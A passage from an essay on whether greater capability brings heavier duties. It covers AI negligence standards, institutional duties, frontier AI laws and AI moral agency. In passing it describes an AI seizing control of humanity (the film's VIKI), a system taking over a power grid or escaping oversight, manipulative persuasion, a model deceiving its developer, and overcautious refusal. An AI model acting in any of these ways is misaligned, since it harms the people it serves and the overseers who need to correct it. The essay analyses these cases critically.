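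Froomkin and colleagues also worry that, in the longer term, if AI systems made nearly all diagnoses, doctors would lose practice and there would be fewer human diagnoses for training and checking later systems. A mistake that a system made every time could then be very hard to notice. They propose that the standard of care should require a doctor to take a meaningful part in diagnosis, but admit that paying for both the doctor and the AI would be expensive. Some newer evidence supports keeping doctors involved. Berz cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of realistic written cases, in which groups that combined people and AI did better than either alone because people and AI made different mistakes.

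Berz does not think that better average accuracy is enough to create a duty to use AI. In English law, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, provided that it stands up to logic. Berz would expect them to use an AI system only if three conditions hold:

- regulators have approved it;
- a body such as NICE, which issues guidance to the National Health Service, has endorsed it;
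- doctors can find out how it works, how well it performs and where it fails.

One of her reasons is that a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor. That fits the superior knowledge rule, which requires an exceptional diagnostician to use her own skill. But this argument would help few doctors, and some of those most likely to rely on it would, like Menlove, trust their own judgement too much.

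Berz also argues that nobody can apply Hand's formula without knowing roughly what the risks are, and that good averages can hide bad results for minorities. These are good reasons to demand careful testing, but weaker reasons to demand an explanation of how a system reaches its answers. Doctors often prescribe drugs without knowing the details of the trials, as Berz accepts, because they know the drugs met clear standards of safety and effectiveness. If AI systems had to pass equally good tests, including tests on the groups they might fail, her view would be much closer to that of Froomkin and colleagues.

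Still, history supports her insistence on approval and endorsement. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies' heartbeats would halve deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Froomkin and colleagues report that later studies undermined this claim, but doctors continued to lose malpractice cases for not using the monitoring properly. A court that raises the standard of care too early can make doctors use a tool that does not work.

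### Diamantis's standard for AI

These cases are about people who use tools, but if an AI system drives a car by itself, there may be no driver to compare with a reasonable person. In *Reasonable Robots*, Abbott (2020) proposed that negligence law should judge what such a system does rather than its design, partly because that would be simpler. A court would then need to know how well a reasonable AI system behaves.

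Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, thinks that human behaviour is too low a bar, because AI can and should do better than people at many tasks. But there are often too few AI systems to compare one only with other AI systems. He therefore proposes that an AI system be considered negligent if it causes injuries more often than the combined average for all people and AI systems doing the same thing.

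Suppose people drive 900 million miles a year and have 2 accidents per million miles, while AI systems drive 100 million miles and have 1 per million. That makes 1,800 + 100 = 1,900 accidents in 1,000 million miles, a joint rate of 1.9 per million. A few years later, people and AI systems drive 500 million miles each at the same rates, which makes 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 accidents and a joint rate of 1.5. The standard has risen because the safer drivers now cover a larger share of the miles. A system with 1.7 accidents per million miles would have met the earlier standard but fails the later one, although it has not become any worse.

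Diamantis claims that this would encourage firms to release all the systems that make people safer overall, and only those. That depends on whose driving a new system replaces. A system with a rate of 1.7 makes the roads more dangerous, and should stay off them, if it replaces a typical mile in the later year, which has a rate of 1.5. If it replaces a human driver with a rate of 2, it prevents 3 accidents in every 10 million miles. Making the firm pay for the 17 that still happen could lead it to withdraw the system, and then those 3 would happen too.

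People injured by a system that passes the test would also get nothing. In a 2024 interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis confirmed that a firm would not be liable even if its self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone, as long as its system had fewer accidents than the baseline. Over 100 million miles, a system with 1.7 accidents per million miles would have 170 accidents, compared with 200 for human drivers. In the first year the firm would pay for none of the 170, whereas careless human drivers would have had to pay for many of the 200. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, expected a similar problem when people rely on AI tools. Errors would become statistically certain results of the technology rather than anyone's fault, so fewer people might be injured, but those who were would often get no compensation.

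*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* offers a partial remedy. An injured person could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness if an AI model did something that closely resembled a deliberate wrong or a crime, or that clearly fell short of what people may expect of a safe system. A self-driving car that drove along a crowded pavement in clear weather would presumably meet this test, however good its record was.

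Averages can also hide dangerous behaviour. Suppose a system has 0.5 accidents per million miles over 90 million ordinary miles, and 10 per million over 10 million miles in heavy rain. Its overall rate is 1.45, so it passes both tests. But if people have 4 accidents per million miles in heavy rain, the system is two and a half times as dangerous as they are in those conditions. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* proposes that self-driving cars should have to be about ten times safer than people overall and never worse than people in any one set of driving conditions. This system would fail the second requirement.

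New systems would be hard to judge fairly, because accidents are rare and partly a matter of luck. A system whose true rate is 1.7 accidents per million miles has about an even chance of two or more accidents in its first million miles, which would put its recorded rate above the limit of 1.9. A court would need far more data to tell whether a system was bad or just unlucky.

The most serious objection is that Diamantis's standard judges a system by its rivals' results rather than by what its maker could have done. A firm whose cars had only 1 accident per million miles could ignore a cheap software fix that would have prevented a tenth of those accidents and still avoid liability. By the same reasoning, a tug company with an average safety record would not have needed radios. Hand's formula and the superior knowledge rule would both count against the firm, particularly if its engineers knew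 about the fix. Accident rates seem more useful as a minimum standard, with firms also liable for harm they could have prevented at little cost.

But firms may respond to such a rule by avoiding knowledge that could count against them. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* warns that the threat of liability can discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their systems, even though society relies on them to find those risks. The trade principle gives some protection, because a firm cannot excuse itself by not knowing what a reasonable firm in its business would have known, but it helps little when no firm has looked for the danger. The article therefore calls for regulation before any harm occurs, with government bodies or independent experts checking that developers investigate the risks properly.

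## Heavier legal duties on powerful institutions

Besides the general standard of reasonable care, the law puts special duties on some powerful parties, such as railways, trustees, dominant firms and states. These duties may arise from a party's skill, its control over someone's affairs, other people's dependence on it, or its size. The source matters because a duty that comes from controlling someone's money, for example, is weak evidence of what a strong swimmer owes a stranger.

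### Common carriers

By the late nineteenth century, nearly every American state required common carriers, businesses that transport anyone who pays, to take more than reasonable care. New York demanded "the utmost care, so far as human skill and foresight can go". In *Bethel v. New York City Transit Authority*, Judge Levine (1998) wrote that the rule arose mainly because people saw rapid public transport as extremely dangerous and because passengers depended completely on the carrier for their safety. A railway passenger could not inspect the boiler or slow the train down.

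In June 1989 Bethel boarded a bus in Manhattan and sat on a seat that folded up to make room for wheelchairs. The seat collapsed, severely injuring his back. He could not show that the Transit Authority knew about the fault, but he argued that a proper inspection during repairs 11 days earlier would have revealed it. The trial judge told the jury that the Authority owed its passengers the highest degree of care, and Bethel won. New York's highest court ordered a new trial and abolished the highest-care rule.

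Levine thought ordinary negligence law could serve the same purpose, because a jury can consider both danger and dependence when it decides what was reasonable. Public transport had also become at least as safe as private travel. And the old rule was oddly limited, since a passenger hurt by a worn brake could rely on it but one hurt because the driver braked too late could not.

In New York, a bus company and a private motorist both owe reasonable care, but the bus company must do more to meet that standard. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash that would do $100,000 of harm to each person aboard. The expected loss is $10 for a motorist driving alone and $500 for a bus carrying 50 people. Hand's formula requires a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it prevents, so a $200 inspection that removes the risk is optional for the motorist and compulsory for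 the bus company. California's Civil Code still holds carriers to a higher standard, the utmost care. In both states, a firm with one bus owes its passengers the same duty as a firm with a thousand.

### Fiduciaries

A fiduciary, such as a trustee, company director or lawyer, must be loyal to another person because she has discretion over that person's affairs. The other person depends on her to use that discretion well and often cannot check whether she does.

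In Keech v. Sandford, an English case from 1726, a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The court made him give up the lease and the profits, even though the child could not have had it. The judge worried that if trustees could profit from a landlord's refusal, few leases would be renewed for the children, since only the trustee would know how hard he had tried.

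The duty of loyalty is strict because the weaker party cannot watch the stronger one. Some writers propose fiduciary duties for AI assistants for the same reason. A trustee's duty of loyalty does not depend on skill, though English law expects more care from a trustee with special knowledge.

Fiduciary duty is a poor model for beneficence. A trustee's power over a child's money obliges her to use it for that child. Singer might want her to spend it on famine relief, where it would do much more good, but she may not do so unless the trust allows it.

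### Dominant firms

European competition law forbids firms to abuse a dominant position, meaning enough market power to act largely independently of rivals and customers. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 7 October 1981* (1981) followed a Dutch tyre dealer's 1977 complaint about Michelin's Dutch subsidiary. Michelin sold more than half of the new replacement tyres for lorries and buses in the Netherlands, and gave dealers discounts for meeting yearly sales targets. The Commission fined it 680,000 ecus, the unit of account that preceded the euro.

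In Michelin v. Commission (1983), the European Court of Justice upheld most of the Commission's decision but reduced the fine. It held that a dominant firm has a "special responsibility" not to let its conduct impair genuine competition. In a later judgment, the Court explained that calling a firm dominant is not in itself a criticism, and that the responsibility applies whatever caused the dominance, so a firm that won its customers by making better tyres has the same responsibility as one that was lucky.

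An invented example shows why the same discount can be harmless from a small firm and harmful from a dominant one. A dealer pays €200 per tyre and gets 2% back on the whole year's purchases, or €4,000, if he buys 1,000. A rival that can compete for all 1,000 tyres can match the offer by charging €196. But if the dealer's customers insist on the dominant brand for 950 of them, the rival can compete only for the other 50. It must then make up the whole €4,000 on those 50 tyres, which means cutting its price by €80, to €120.

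The lawyer Allendesalazar (2007) suggests that "special responsibility" would be less controversial if it only indicated when a firm should realise that its practices might exclude rivals, and did not define what counts as abuse. That seems right. Because of its position, the firm should check the effects of its discounts, but only those effects can show that a discount is harmful. On this reading the duty resembles the superior knowledge rule, with market power in place of expertise. It is mostly a duty not to do damage, and only occasionally requires a dominant firm to help its rivals, for example by giving them access to something they cannot do without.

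According to Agence Europe's *Commission imposes fine on Michelin (France) for abusive behaviour* (2001), the Commission later fined Michelin €19.7 million for behaviour in France similar to that in the first case.

### States that could have prevented a genocide

The Genocide Convention requires states to prevent and punish genocide. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men after capturing the town of Srebrenica. Bosnia brought a case against Serbia, and the International Court of Justice (2007) found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide, although it had neither committed it nor been complicit in it.

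The duty to prevent genocide is one of due diligence. A state must use all the means reasonably available to it, but it does not have to succeed. Its obligations depend on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit genocide, which varies with its distance from the events and its political and other links with those people. A state may also act only as international law permits, so a powerful army does not give it a duty to invade. The duty arises as soon as the state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide.

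Yugoslavia, whose responsibility Serbia inherited, had closer political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serbs than any other party to the Convention. On 14 July 1995 the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, told President Milošević in Belgrade that he was seriously concerned about Srebrenica. The court found no sign that Yugoslavia then did anything to prevent the killings.

Serbia could not escape responsibility by arguing that its efforts to prevent the genocide would have failed. The court thought this irrelevant, partly because several states acting together might succeed where one would not. Finley's answer to the idle swimmers Smith and Jones was similar. But although Serbia's influence gave it a duty to act, Bosnia received only a formal declaration that Serbia had broken the Convention. It received no compensation, because it had not shown that Serbia's efforts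 would have prevented the genocide. This is a serious weakness where many states have some influence, since each could fail to act and then avoid paying compensation by arguing that it might not have made a difference.

The International Court of Justice's judgment on Serbia comes closer than anything else in this area of law to a duty based on the power to help. But much of Serbia's influence came from having supported the people who did the killing. The court found that withdrawing Yugoslavia's military and financial support would have greatly constrained the Bosnian Serb authorities. The court's test does not require such a history, so a state with leverage through trade alone might also meet it. However, the court specified that it was interpreting only the Genocide Convention.

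### Climate change and differing capabilities

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. The opinion is not binding, though Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) calls it authoritative guidance. It was only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the court's nearly 80 years, according to the American Society of International Law.

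The climate treaties rest on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Every state must help protect the climate, but what each must do depends on how much it has contributed to the problem and what it can do now. Under the 1992 Framework Convention, all states must have climate policies, listed developed countries must do more, and some of those must also help poorer countries meet the costs. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set numerical targets for listed countries only. The 2015 Paris Agreement requires a plan from every state, reflecting its highest possible ambition, and keeps developed countries' duty to provide money.

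A state's contribution to climate change may not match its capability to address it. A country that industrialised early and later became poor did much of the damage but can now do little about it, while a newly rich one may be in the opposite position. Fixed lists of countries also go out of date. The opinion cites an estimate that 42% of the greenhouse gases people emitted between the start of industrialisation and 2019 came after 1990, so some countries that counted as minor emitters when states signed the first treaty no longer do.

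The court therefore held that simply dividing countries into developed and developing is not enough. Each state must use "all the means at its disposal", and due diligence requires more of a state as its economy and capacity grow. This is the clearest statement in the areas of law discussed here that duties grow with capability. A state that cannot obtain or act on the relevant science may have an excuse, but poverty is not a general exemption. States must also look for the scientific information they need, a duty that resembles Jonas's duty to find out, so deliberate ignorance is a poor defence.

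In this opinion, a state's capability affects how much it must do to prevent harm, but the duty itself exists because activities under every state's control add to the danger. Capability has a more independent role in the treaties' finance rules, which oblige rich countries to help others cut emissions and adapt.

Altiorem's *The ICJ's advisory opinion on climate change* describes a book whose contributors examine what the opinion omits about historical responsibility and differentiated obligations. The court discussed both only in general terms and declined to decide what any particular state owed. A government can therefore accept the principle of differentiated obligations and still dispute its fair share.

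### Thresholds for platforms and AI developers

Recent technology laws often replace such judgements with a numerical threshold. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The Act uses size as a proxy for the number of people a badly run service could harm. Every year, these companies must assess the risks their services create, including risks to elections and children, and take steps to reduce them. They must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. These duties were in force in late 2026. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, when it fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

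The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act's timetable allowed the Commission to fine developers from August 2026.

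California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two thresholds. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general model using more than 10^26 operations. It must publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and report an imminent danger to life within 24 hours. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and report regularly to the state on risks from models it uses internally. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also protects employees who report serious dangers, and leaves it to the state's Attorney General to seek civil penalties.

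SB 53 was in force in late 2026, and American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws. But these laws mostly require disclosure. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that nothing sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. The law's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It excludes a hack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage, unless the model deceived its own developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

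California may soon go further. In September 2026 Governor Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent checks and kill switches, and around the start of December the Attorney General and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

### Whether computing power measures capability

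The computing power used to train a model measures its capability only indirectly, but it is easier to determine in advance than capability itself. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, and outsiders can estimate the amount from the chips involved. A developer that wants to avoid regulation also has little reason to test its model's capability thoroughly.

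The main problem with training thresholds is that developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing. If better methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take only about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later, which is below both the Californian and the European thresholds. Training thresholds also leave out the computing a model uses when people run it, and more of that can improve its performance on hard problems. And SB 53 covers only models trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks, so it would not cover a model trained solely on virus genomes, however dangerous it was.

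Computing power therefore seems more useful for choosing which models to examine than for deciding what their developers owe. The EU Act partly works this way. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the threshold suggests, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. SB 53 makes large developers define and assess dangerous capabilities themselves, but it has no similar way to cover a model trained with less than 10^26 operations. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats which companies to cover as an open question.

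The revenue threshold is harder to defend. If two companies train equally dangerous models and one earns $600 million while the other earns $400 million, only the first must publish a safety plan. The legislature reasonably wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but a company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations can presumably afford to write a plan.

### Where the comparison with moral duty fails

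Almost none of these duties rest on capability alone. A bus company has taken passengers aboard, a trustee holds someone else's property, and a dominant firm can damage a market with an ordinary discount. Climate law adjusts what states must do about a danger they help to create. The law therefore offers good support for the view that capability makes an agent's existing duties more demanding, but much less for the view that capability creates duties to strangers. The Bosnia judgment is the best example of capability creating such a duty, though an imperfect one.

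Legal duties also depend on things that matter little in morality. Serbia broke its duty to prevent genocide only because the genocide took place. A government that ignored the same warnings would have broken no law if no genocide had followed, but its leaders would have behaved just as badly. A platform does not suddenly owe the public more, morally, when its 45-millionth user signs up, though firms need a threshold they can see in advance. A state can also leave the Paris Agreement by giving notice, while a person cannot end the duty to save a drowning child that way. Even then, if the court is right, other duties to protect the climate would still bind the state.

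Institutions also bear burdens differently from people. A bus company can raise fares to cover the cost of better inspections, and it has no friendships or music to give up to meet its duties. Strict duties on companies are therefore weak evidence that a gifted person must accept equally demanding ones.

A powerful institution can obey these laws and still act wrongly. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and discovers that the model can help amateurs make a biological weapon. The company is below the threshold in SB 53, so the Act does not require it to tell anyone, but releasing the model without disclosing the danger would plainly be wrong.

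## What changes when the capable agent is an AI

In that example, most people would blame the company, not the model. This is easy to accept when the model only answers questions, but harder when an AI system works alone for days and does things its makers did not foresee.

### Whether an AI system can have duties

*A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) describes two main views of what makes something a moral agent. On the standard view, a moral agent must be conscious and rational and have free will or autonomy. Deborah Johnson, one of its main defenders, holds that acting requires beliefs and desires that give the agent a reason to act. She thinks a computer has neither, so it behaves but does not act, and any purposes it has come from its designers.

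On the functionalist view, only a system's behaviour matters. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders require that a system interact with its surroundings, be able to change its own state without an immediate outside cause, and adjust how it does so in response to experience. The machine on the coast would meet these conditions if its floats learned better routes from each rescue.

The main argument for functionalism is that people cannot observe each other's inner states either. A patient decides that her doctor cares about her from what he says and does, so it is hard to explain why she should apply a different standard to a machine that behaves the same way. But this argument may support only the weaker conclusion Linda Johansson draws from it, which is that people should treat such a machine as if it had the relevant mental states. That leaves open whether it does.

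Moral ability also comes in degrees. Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines* uses four levels proposed by the philosopher James Moor. At the first level, a kettle has ethical effects because it can burn someone's hand. At the second, a cash machine that always pays out the right amount behaves honestly without representing honesty. A third-level system represents moral rules and applies them to new situations. For example, a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash might swerve towards the lane with fewer pedestrians to maximise happiness. Only a fourth-level system also has consciousness and free will. Formosa and Ryan think developers have good reasons to build third-level systems for some purposes, and that a crude version of the car is probably already possible. Still, it would be odd to blame the car for swerving, because it cannot question the rule it applies.

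*Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) compares machines with companies, which are also artificial and which people often blame. Courtenage thinks an agent is responsible only if it controls, intends and understands what it does. A machine lacks control because its designers determined the beliefs and desires it acts on, so it is like a person who has been secretly manipulated. A company has control because it makes its choices through its human members.

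Critics of this kind of argument point out that genes and upbringing shape children too, so a rule that excludes machines because somebody designed them might also exclude people. Courtenage allows an exception for machines whose design is weak enough to leave them some freedom. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a long document about the values it wants them to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model's behaviour may not always match those values. Such a failure of training does not give a system the freedom this exception requires, because the system did not choose the accidents of its training any more than it chose its developer's aims.

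Behdadi and Munthe think this debate gives little practical guidance. They would instead ask how far to include AI systems in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as blaming people. They discuss proposals to treat an AI system like a working dog, with responsibilities that fit its training, or like a child, who gets more responsibility as her abilities develop. A hospital could then decide whether its diagnostic system must give reasons without first settling whether the system is conscious. Behdadi and Munthe admit that any test strict enough to keep AI systems out may also exclude some people.

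Being a moral agent might not qualify an AI for every role. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, imagines AI systems that respond competently to moral reasons but feel nothing. She accepts that they would be genuine moral agents, but thinks people should sometimes prefer a human decision-maker where relationships and some forms of responsibility are involved. For example, a family might let such a system choose which scan to do first, but want a doctor who can feel regret to help them decide whether to stop treatment.

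### The responsibility gap

Suppose the floats on the coast learn to approach bathers at high speed from behind, and one breaks a bather's arm. Nobody programmed or knew about this behavior, and it may not make sense to blame the machine. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that makers and operators cannot be morally responsible for what a learning machine does when they cannot predict it. This would leave a responsibility gap, a harm that looks like wrongdoing but for which nobody is to blame.

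Matthias seems to require too much foresight. A dog's owner cannot predict which child it will bite, but she knows that dogs bite and can keep it on a lead. The survey company could likewise have expected that floats learning by trial and error among bathers would sometimes hurt someone, and could have limited their speed. A gap remains only if nobody could have expected that kind of harm, or if everyone took reasonable care. In those cases, ordinary accidents also leave nobody to blame.

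Several philosophers would fill the gap by sharing responsibility among designers, investors and users. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens think this works only if a person agrees to take on the responsibility, so the gap would remain if everybody refused. A state could then assign the responsibility. Behdadi and Munthe argue that if the AI system is a moral agent that deserves blame, nobody can remove that blame by volunteering for it. A mother who takes the blame for her adult son's theft does not make him innocent. Tasks and costs can still be shared, however. The survey company can have the task of preventing injuries, and pay for those that happen, even if it does not deserve all the blame.

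The capacity principle helps divide these tasks. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to calculate drug doses. Only the developer can correct a flaw in every copy, so it should test for such flaws. The hospital, as the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use), decides whether a pharmacist checks the doses. A nurse using the system is best placed to check that she has entered the right weight. If she enters 154, the patient's weight in pounds, where the system expects kilograms, the dose may be 2.2 times what it should be.

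These duties change as the system improves. A simple calculator cannot detect that 154 kilograms is wrong, but a more capable system could compare it with the patient's records and ask the nurse to check. The developer should then probably build in that check, although the nurse still has to be careful. If someone instead deliberately gives an AI system false information to get its help, Askell and colleagues think that person takes on at least part of the responsibility for any resulting harm.

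### An agent with nothing to give up

If an AI system has no life of its own that helping others could disrupt, Scheffler's permission to favour one's own interests does not apply to it.

Grau (2010), in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, asks whether robots should be utilitarians, who always do whatever produces the most happiness. He discusses the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot can save either a detective, with a 45% chance of success, or a little girl, with an 11% chance. It saves the detective, who thinks it should have tried to save the girl. A utilitarian could agree with him only if saving the girl were worth at least about 4.1 times as much as saving him. Grau thinks that what really offends the detective is that the robot calculated at all. Bernard Williams similarly complained that a man who saves his wife from danger only after reflecting that morality permits it has "one thought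 too many".

Grau finds Williams's worry about integrity, that utilitarianism can require people to set aside their own commitments, powerful when applied to humans. But a robot's designers may be able to leave such commitments out. Grau even suggests that it may be wrong to give a robot projects of its own and then make it sacrifice them, which is a reason not to give it any.

Grau thinks robots should not treat people as utilitarians would. In the film, a computer called VIKI takes control of humanity by force to save it from itself. Grau sees no sign that its predictions are wrong, but he thinks people have a right not to be sacrificed for others, whoever does the sacrificing. A robot's victims would still have this complaint even if the robot had no commitments of its own that utilitarianism could make it give up. Grau would allow robots that lack individual identities to treat each other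 as utilitarians would, so that one could be sacrificed to save five.

The idea that an agent has unlimited duties because it has nothing to lose faces a further difficulty. On the standard view, a moral agent needs consciousness and desires, which would probably also give it something to lose, so a robot without them would have no duties. The idea makes sense for the unfeeling moral agents that Semler imagines, or if functionalism is true. Otherwise the duties belong to the robot's owner, who does have something to lose.

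Even if an AI system itself loses nothing, somebody pays for the computing power it uses. If diagnosing a rare disease costs five cents in computing, diagnosing 60 million patients would cost $3 million, which a large company could easily afford. If each case took as much work as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the network test, at $168, the bill would be about $10 billion. The same chips could also be used for other valuable work, such as searching for new drugs. The total expense and the competing uses can limit what the owner must do, but a single five-cent diagnosis is still not a serious burden.

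An AI system with interests could also lose something itself by helping others. Courtenage mentions Klara, a robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who cares for a sick girl. Klara believes she can cure the girl by destroying a certain machine, but to do so she must give up some of the fluid that keeps her working. *The ethics of robot servitude* (Petersen, 2007) defends designing robots that want to serve people. Such robots might lose nothing by serving, though a robot that wanted to care for one particular girl would still lose something if it had to leave her to help strangers. Designers could avoid the problem by not giving robots interests. *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010) stresses that robots are artefacts, so people have to ask what they should try to build.

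### The dispute over model welfare

People disagree about whether current AI systems have interests. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new rules on abusive behaviour towards its models, which took effect on 12 November. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the rules ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" only in extreme cases, and do not cover ordinary frustration, dark creative themes or model testing. Anthropic says it does not know whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being that others can wrong, but thinks the possibility is serious enough to justify caution.

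Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, thinks this is a dangerous mistake. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he argues that AI systems feel nothing and that consciousness is very likely biological. He also objects that Claude's expressions of uncertainty about its moral status are not evidence of anything, because Anthropic trains Claude on a text that describes that status as uncertain. His main worry is that an AI system that believes it may have rights could be impossible to control. He says Microsoft will not adopt comparable measures, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026).

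The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Banning pointless cruelty takes almost nothing from users, so even a small chance that models can suffer might justify it. Suleyman's argument about control mostly concerns what Anthropic teaches its models about themselves, and it could be correct even if models have interests. He is right that a model's trained statements about its feelings prove little, but this is also true of trained denials. Neither position makes much difference to whether an AI system should help in an emergency, because a small chance that one more diagnosis slightly burdens a model is a poor reason to leave a patient untreated.

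### Why greater capability may call for restraint

An AI system that loses nothing by helping may still have to hold back, and some of the reasons get stronger as it becomes more capable.

Copies of the same AI system make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 clinics each see one patient with an unusual rash, and each doctor has a 2% chance of missing the disease that causes it. On average, they miss it in 20 patients. If every patient also sees a second doctor whose mistakes are independent of the first's, the average falls to 0.4. Now suppose all the clinics use one AI system, which has a 2% chance of being unable to recognise this rash. The average is again 20, but there is a 98% chance that the system misses the disease in nobody and a 2% chance that it misses it in all 1,000 patients. A second opinion from another copy would not help, because it would make the same mistake. The developer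 therefore needs to test the system more thoroughly than a single doctor would need to be tested, and clinics need a check that doesn't rely on another copy, even if the system is as accurate as a doctor on average.

Large numbers of users also change the risk of misuse. If one in a million people who ask a question is a poisoner, a chemist who answers it once will almost certainly not help a poisoner, but an AI system that answers it a million times has about a 63% chance of helping at least one. Askell and colleagues describe Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices", and suggest imagining 1,000 people sending the same message. They think Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million would use them to hurt people, but should help with other tasks even if most users mean harm, because the harm would be small.

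That comparison overstates the case for refusal, because the other users get useful answers and the ratio of expected harm to benefit is the same for the AI system as for the chemist. Scale matters more when the possible harm is catastrophic, such as an epidemic, or when it arises only because many people get the same answer. A teacher who tells her class how to vote influences thirty people, but an AI system that did the same with 50 million users could make a whole country's opinions more alike, which is one of the effects that worry Askell and colleagues.

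An agent should often leave some of its persuasive ability unused. Askell and colleagues define manipulation as influencing people by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. Most customers can recognise a salesman's flattery, but they would find it much harder to notice or resist a system that had learned exactly which phrases work on them. Askell and colleagues want Claude to rely on evidence and sound argument, and to appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant.

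Greater knowledge also makes it more tempting to override people's choices for their own good. Grau notes that such paternalism offends partly because paternalists often do not know what is best. A very capable AI system might know, which would weaken that objection, but people are also entitled to make their own choices. If an AI system knows that one in fifty climbers dies on the route a climber has chosen, it should tell her, but it should not secretly cancel her flight.

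An agent can also lack a mandate, meaning authority from others to act. The lifeguard has one from the council, but a system that took over a power grid to prevent a blackout would not have one. Askell and colleagues accept a strict version of this limit. They do not want Claude to undermine appropriate human oversight even to stop someone else's attack with a biological weapon. They admit that this has unattractive implications but accept them because they want Claude's behaviour to be predictable. Singer's principle seems to support intervening, since preventing such an attack would be worth almost any sacrifice. The restriction is still reasonable if a system that thinks it has good reasons to escape oversight is much more likely to be mistaken, or to have been tricked, than to be right.

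Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* makes a related criticism. People trust senior professionals to use their own judgement partly because those professionals can be sued, be fired or lose their licences. Claude has similar discretion without facing these consequences. If this is correct, skill alone does not earn discretion. That is a good reason to let an AI system make fewer decisions alone, but it does not reduce what its developer owes.

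Most of these reasons concern what a system does on its own initiative or how it influences people, and they rarely justify refusing someone who asks for ordinary help. Askell and colleagues count excessive caution as a real drawback. A patient who asks an AI system what her blood test means has given it the mandate it needs to explain the result.

### The double standard argument

All this may seem to require more of AI than people require of each other. Dywer (2023) makes this complaint in *The Overdemandingness of AI Ethics*, about the demands on people who design and deploy AI systems as well as those on the systems themselves. She also argues that some of the demands are impossible to meet. For example, nobody can make a deep-learning model's workings transparent to most ordinary people, and since ought implies can, nobody has a duty to do so.

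This conclusion is limited, because the impossibility of meeting a standard excuses only someone who has a good reason to use the AI system anyway. A surgeon who cannot perform an operation safely has no duty to perform it safely, but she does have a duty not to attempt it if a better surgeon is available. Similarly, a court that cannot explain how an AI system assesses prisoners may have no duty to explain it, but it can go back to using judges. A hospital might have a good reason to use its system if the system makes far fewer mistakes than its doctors do.

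An obvious reply to the complaint about double standards is that AI is more powerful than any ordinary person. Dywer answers that it would then be strange to judge AI with ethical concepts meant for less powerful humans. But people already adapt those concepts to power, as when they expect more care from a bus company than from a motorist. Power can also make a higher standard cheaper to meet. Suppose a thorough test of diagnostic accuracy costs $1 million. Spread over one year's patients, that is $1,000 each for a doctor who sees 1,000 and ten cents each for an AI system that sees 10 million.

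Power justifies some higher standards but not all. The number of people at risk is a good reason for more testing, and a system's speed is a good reason to make sure someone can stop it. Neither is a reason to demand a full explanation of every decision, which human doctors cannot give either. Surveys and experiments can test whether people in fact judge machines more harshly.

Dywer does not want compliance with rules to replace ethics, as she thinks it did in business ethics. She suggests extending old concepts or creating new ones, such as one richer than reliability but weaker than trust. A patient whose doses come from an AI system would want to know how often it makes mistakes with people like her and who will act when it does. She could learn both without believing that the system cares about her.

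## How people judge capable people and machines

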